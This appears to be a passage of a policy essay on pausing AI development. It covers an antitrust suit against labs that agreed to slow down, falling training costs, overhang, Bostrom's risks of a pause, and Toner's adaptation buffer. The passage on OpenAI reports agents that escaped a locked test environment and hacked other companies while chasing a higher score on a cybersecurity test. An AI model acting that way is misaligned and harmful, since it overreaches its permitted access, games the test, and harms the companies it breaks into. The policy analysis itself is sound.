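
Anthropic also faces growing criticism from the AI safety researchers who were once its closest allies, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have found the precautions reassuring, or simply expected a six-week delay to cost the company little.

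On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law on 12 September by agreeing to slow down together. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less, and they cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination.

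According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to private companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements.

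If the court agrees with them, companies could pause alone or under a law, but they could not agree with each other to pause. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and passing a law takes time, so the suit threatens the one kind of joint pause that could begin quickly. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least enable them to talk.

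Some companies have already paused alone after a scare. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training as a result. Altman later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden". According to a Fortune headline, OpenAI paused training again in September after another escape.

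Researchers disagree about whether to slow down. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred a slower pace than the current one, 38% a faster one and 27% no change. Many who wanted faster progress must have recognised serious dangers, because more than a third of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

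The American public is more cautious. In April 2023, a YouGov poll found that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research group, put support at 51% that month, so the result depends a good deal on how pollsters ask. In a 2025 poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. But fewer people might support a pause if it meant losing their job or waiting longer for a treatment they needed.

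### How falling costs would weaken a restriction

A restriction on AI would have to keep up with costs that fall unusually fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has been falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. They estimate that this cost is falling four times as fast as the cost of reading DNA, and 54 times as fast as the cost of electricity fell in the century before 1973.

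Their figure is an average over five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same rate as about 47% a quarter since 2023. This rate is for the price of using a finished model, so it matters most for restrictions on who may use AI. If a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can already be downloaded, each fall in price lets more people run the model.

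The effect of a ban on training depends on how much training costs. In a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Chips also do roughly 30% more work per dollar each year, so the total cost of training falls about 3.7-fold. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $27 million after one year, $7 million after two and $2 million after three.

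Without new restrictions, the yearly risk that such a ban ends would therefore probably grow, as in the least favourable example of how bans fail. In the first year, only a few rich companies and governments could break it. A few years later, many universities and criminal groups might be able to afford the same training run.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Models can keep improving under a limit of 10²⁴ operations if researchers keep finding more efficient methods. The table shows how many operations it would take today to train a model as good as the best the limit would allow later. The first column of results assumes that methods improve at the rate Ho and colleagues found, and the second assumes that a research ban cuts that rate to a third.

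| Years after the limit begins | Research continues as before | Research slows to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 20 | 10³³ | 10²⁷ |

For comparison, Epoch AI, the research group that also published Roodman's findings, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the largest training run of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶. People could legally train a model as good as the one from that 2025 run after six years if research continued at its previous pace, or after 18 years if it slowed to a third of that pace.

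The coalition could lower the limit as methods improved, but the limit would soon become too low to enforce. After five years of unrestricted research, the coalition would have to reduce it about 180-fold to keep capability at its starting level. A single H100 could then reach the limit in about two months, and inspectors cannot watch every chip.

These figures may exaggerate how fast the limit would weaken. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that the largest efficiency gains depend on scale, and that progress on small models has been far slower than earlier estimates implied. If so, a limit on scale would slow progress in methods. It would also leave researchers with fewer large experiments to learn from.

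Research is much harder to monitor than chips. The draft treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor it, and the restrictions cover research that would undermine inspections as well as research leading towards superintelligence. Chips are a good target by Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban, because they are expensive and come from a few factories, whereas an idea for a better training method needs no visible equipment once someone has had it. Restricting research also comes closer than restricting chips to the relinquishment that Bill Joy proposed, and it would affect scientists who don't want to build anything dangerous.

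### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think a halt is feasible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute that drafted the treaty, argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so they propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and ignored every warning, they think other countries should be willing to destroy it by force.

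Yudkowsky and Soares base their case that AI progress could be halted partly on the equipment it requires. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, these companies depend on machines from a single Dutch firm, and large data centres use enough electricity to attract attention. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that countries made far greater sacrifices in the Second World War than giving up further AI progress would require.

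They rely most on leaders' self-interest. Many people in the 1950s expected a nuclear war, and one reason it never came is that the leaders who could start it knew they would suffer too. A leader who believed superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, would have the same reason to hold back and to stop others. The mine treaty did not have this support from self-interest, because a country that gives up mines weakens its own military, while the benefit goes mostly to civilians.

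This argument, like the model in which rival countries pause out of self-interest, depends on governments agreeing about the danger. Leaders had seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities before they had to decide whether to risk a nuclear war, whereas the case that superintelligence is dangerous rests on argument and on the misbehaviour of weaker systems.

Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait to halt AI development, the more likely it is that chips will spread, or that AI will begin improving itself too fast for anyone to negotiate. A halt is therefore easiest to enforce early, but fewer people see the need for one then.

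### The overhang objection

A pause on training would not necessarily stop people from building chips or improving their methods. Bostrom warns that this accumulated progress could cause an explosive advance when the pause ended, before society had got used to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until people could build superintelligence on home computers, when nobody could control it.

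Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, roughly its recent rate. If developers stop training for two years but keep buying chips at the same pace, their first run after the pause could be 16 times as large as their last one before it. Without a pause, they would have reached that size on the same date, but in two steps, with time to study the intermediate model. In this example, the overhang makes the technology arrive more abruptly, though no earlier, and reduces the safety that the pause was supposed to provide.

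Developers would probably buy fewer chips during a long pause, because they would have no large training runs to do. If computing power only doubled each year, the jump after a two-year pause would be fourfold. Supporters of a pause reply that a proper one would also restrict chips and research, and would end only when people agreed it was safe to continue. They add that society would keep adapting to the AI it already had.

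These replies work for the draft treaty but not for a halt on training alone. The objection also matters little for very short delays, because at the fourfold rate available computing power grows by only about 17% in six weeks.

Past technologies offer little support for the fear of an overhang. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched in 2023 for technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after an interruption and found no clear case. But few technologies depend on an input that, like computing power, people can stockpile for other uses, so the absence of examples is only mildly reassuring.

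### Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire

Overhang is one of 14 dangers that Bostrom lists in his paper on the timing of superintelligence. Some concern bad timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If developers ignore a call for a pause and no disaster follows, the people who called for it may lose credibility.

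The work might also move underground, to less scrupulous developers, or to less cooperative countries. If a law exempted national security, the work might move to the armed forces, which would have less public oversight and perhaps less skill at making AI safe. Countries that signed an international agreement might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.

Other dangers come from the campaign itself. It could draw governments' attention to the military value of AI and so intensify the race. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might respond by playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside. Hasty regulation might produce paperwork that slows useful products without making anyone safer.

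The remaining items are downsides of a successful pause. It might cause a recession, and people who expect no growth may fight harder over what there is. Everyone would remain exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. The system that enforced the pause could make the world more authoritarian.

Bostrom gives no probabilities, and several of these dangers come from a pause that fails to stop development. They are reasons to design a pause well, and perhaps not to attempt one if good design is unlikely. His worry about credibility partly came true after 2023, when developers ignored the letter and no catastrophe followed. Even so, more than a thousand of their employees raised the subject again three years later. Bostrom also allows that an unsuccessful campaign might do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

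The final danger Bostrom describes is that a brief moratorium becomes a "permaban". He fears that it might last too long, whereas critics of bans usually expect them to collapse. People might always intend to resume development but never right now, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. Or the people in charge might always be healthy enough to benefit from waiting a few more decades, and their successors would then be in the same position.

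The American ban on supersonic flight lasted partly because there was no agreed noise standard. A ban on superintelligence could also last for a similar reason. There is no agreed test for whether superintelligence is safe, and a treaty that required broad scientific agreement before the ban was lifted could stay in force for as long as a substantial minority of scientists objected. Whether this would be a failure depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Bostrom thinks such a lasting ban would give up an immense benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no time limit, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

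The risk of a permanent ban also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to pause, because this needs no new authority and the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, and would be harder to lift if it came from a broad movement against AI. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development would stop in every country.

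The safest kind of pause by this standard is also the shortest. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or six to 12 months ahead of China. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries could instead agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

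### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested a different way to find time in her 2025 essay "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse". Only a few well-funded developers have AI systems with a dangerous ability when it first appears, and others acquire them as costs fall and methods spread. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare for when almost anyone has the ability. Trying to prevent the spread forever would require increasingly intrusive controls.

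The buffer's length depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a harmful task costs $10 million when AI first becomes capable of it, and the danger becomes widespread when the cost reaches $10,000. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the buffer lasts about 2.7 years. If attackers have to train their own model and that cost falls 3.7-fold a year, it lasts about 5.3 years.

The buffer may be much shorter if a developer publishes a capable model for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on one home graphics card were less than a year behind the leading ones. That is enough time to fix many software faults but probably not to pass a law on screening synthetic DNA orders.

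Pausing frontier development delays the start of the buffer but does not necessarily lengthen it, just as a general slowdown leaves the gap between a weapon and its defence unchanged. Developers can lengthen the buffer by withholding a model after building it, provided others do not quickly build their own.

In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news. It held back the full model until November, partly to give others time to study the risks. The delay worked for only six months, because in August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Losing the remaining time did little harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared.

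Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had checked five million times. Anthropic gave 12 partners access through a $100 million programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could look for such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

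The same ability serves attack and defence, so defenders who get it first can use the buffer to repair flaws. They still have to persuade everyone to install the repairs, and a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. The buffer may also have been short. By July OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' systems, which suggests other developers were not far behind.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since stopped the general release of all new frontier models. The company will resume when it has better filters for detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many with the help of its own models.

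Most of this work protects Anthropic and its customers. Hospitals, water companies and small software makers also need to prepare, but they can't unless someone tells them what the withheld models can do. If a company keeps both a model and its abilities secret, the buffer runs out before anyone else knows it has begun. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every leading company could warn governments about these abilities, but someone would still have to pay for the repairs.
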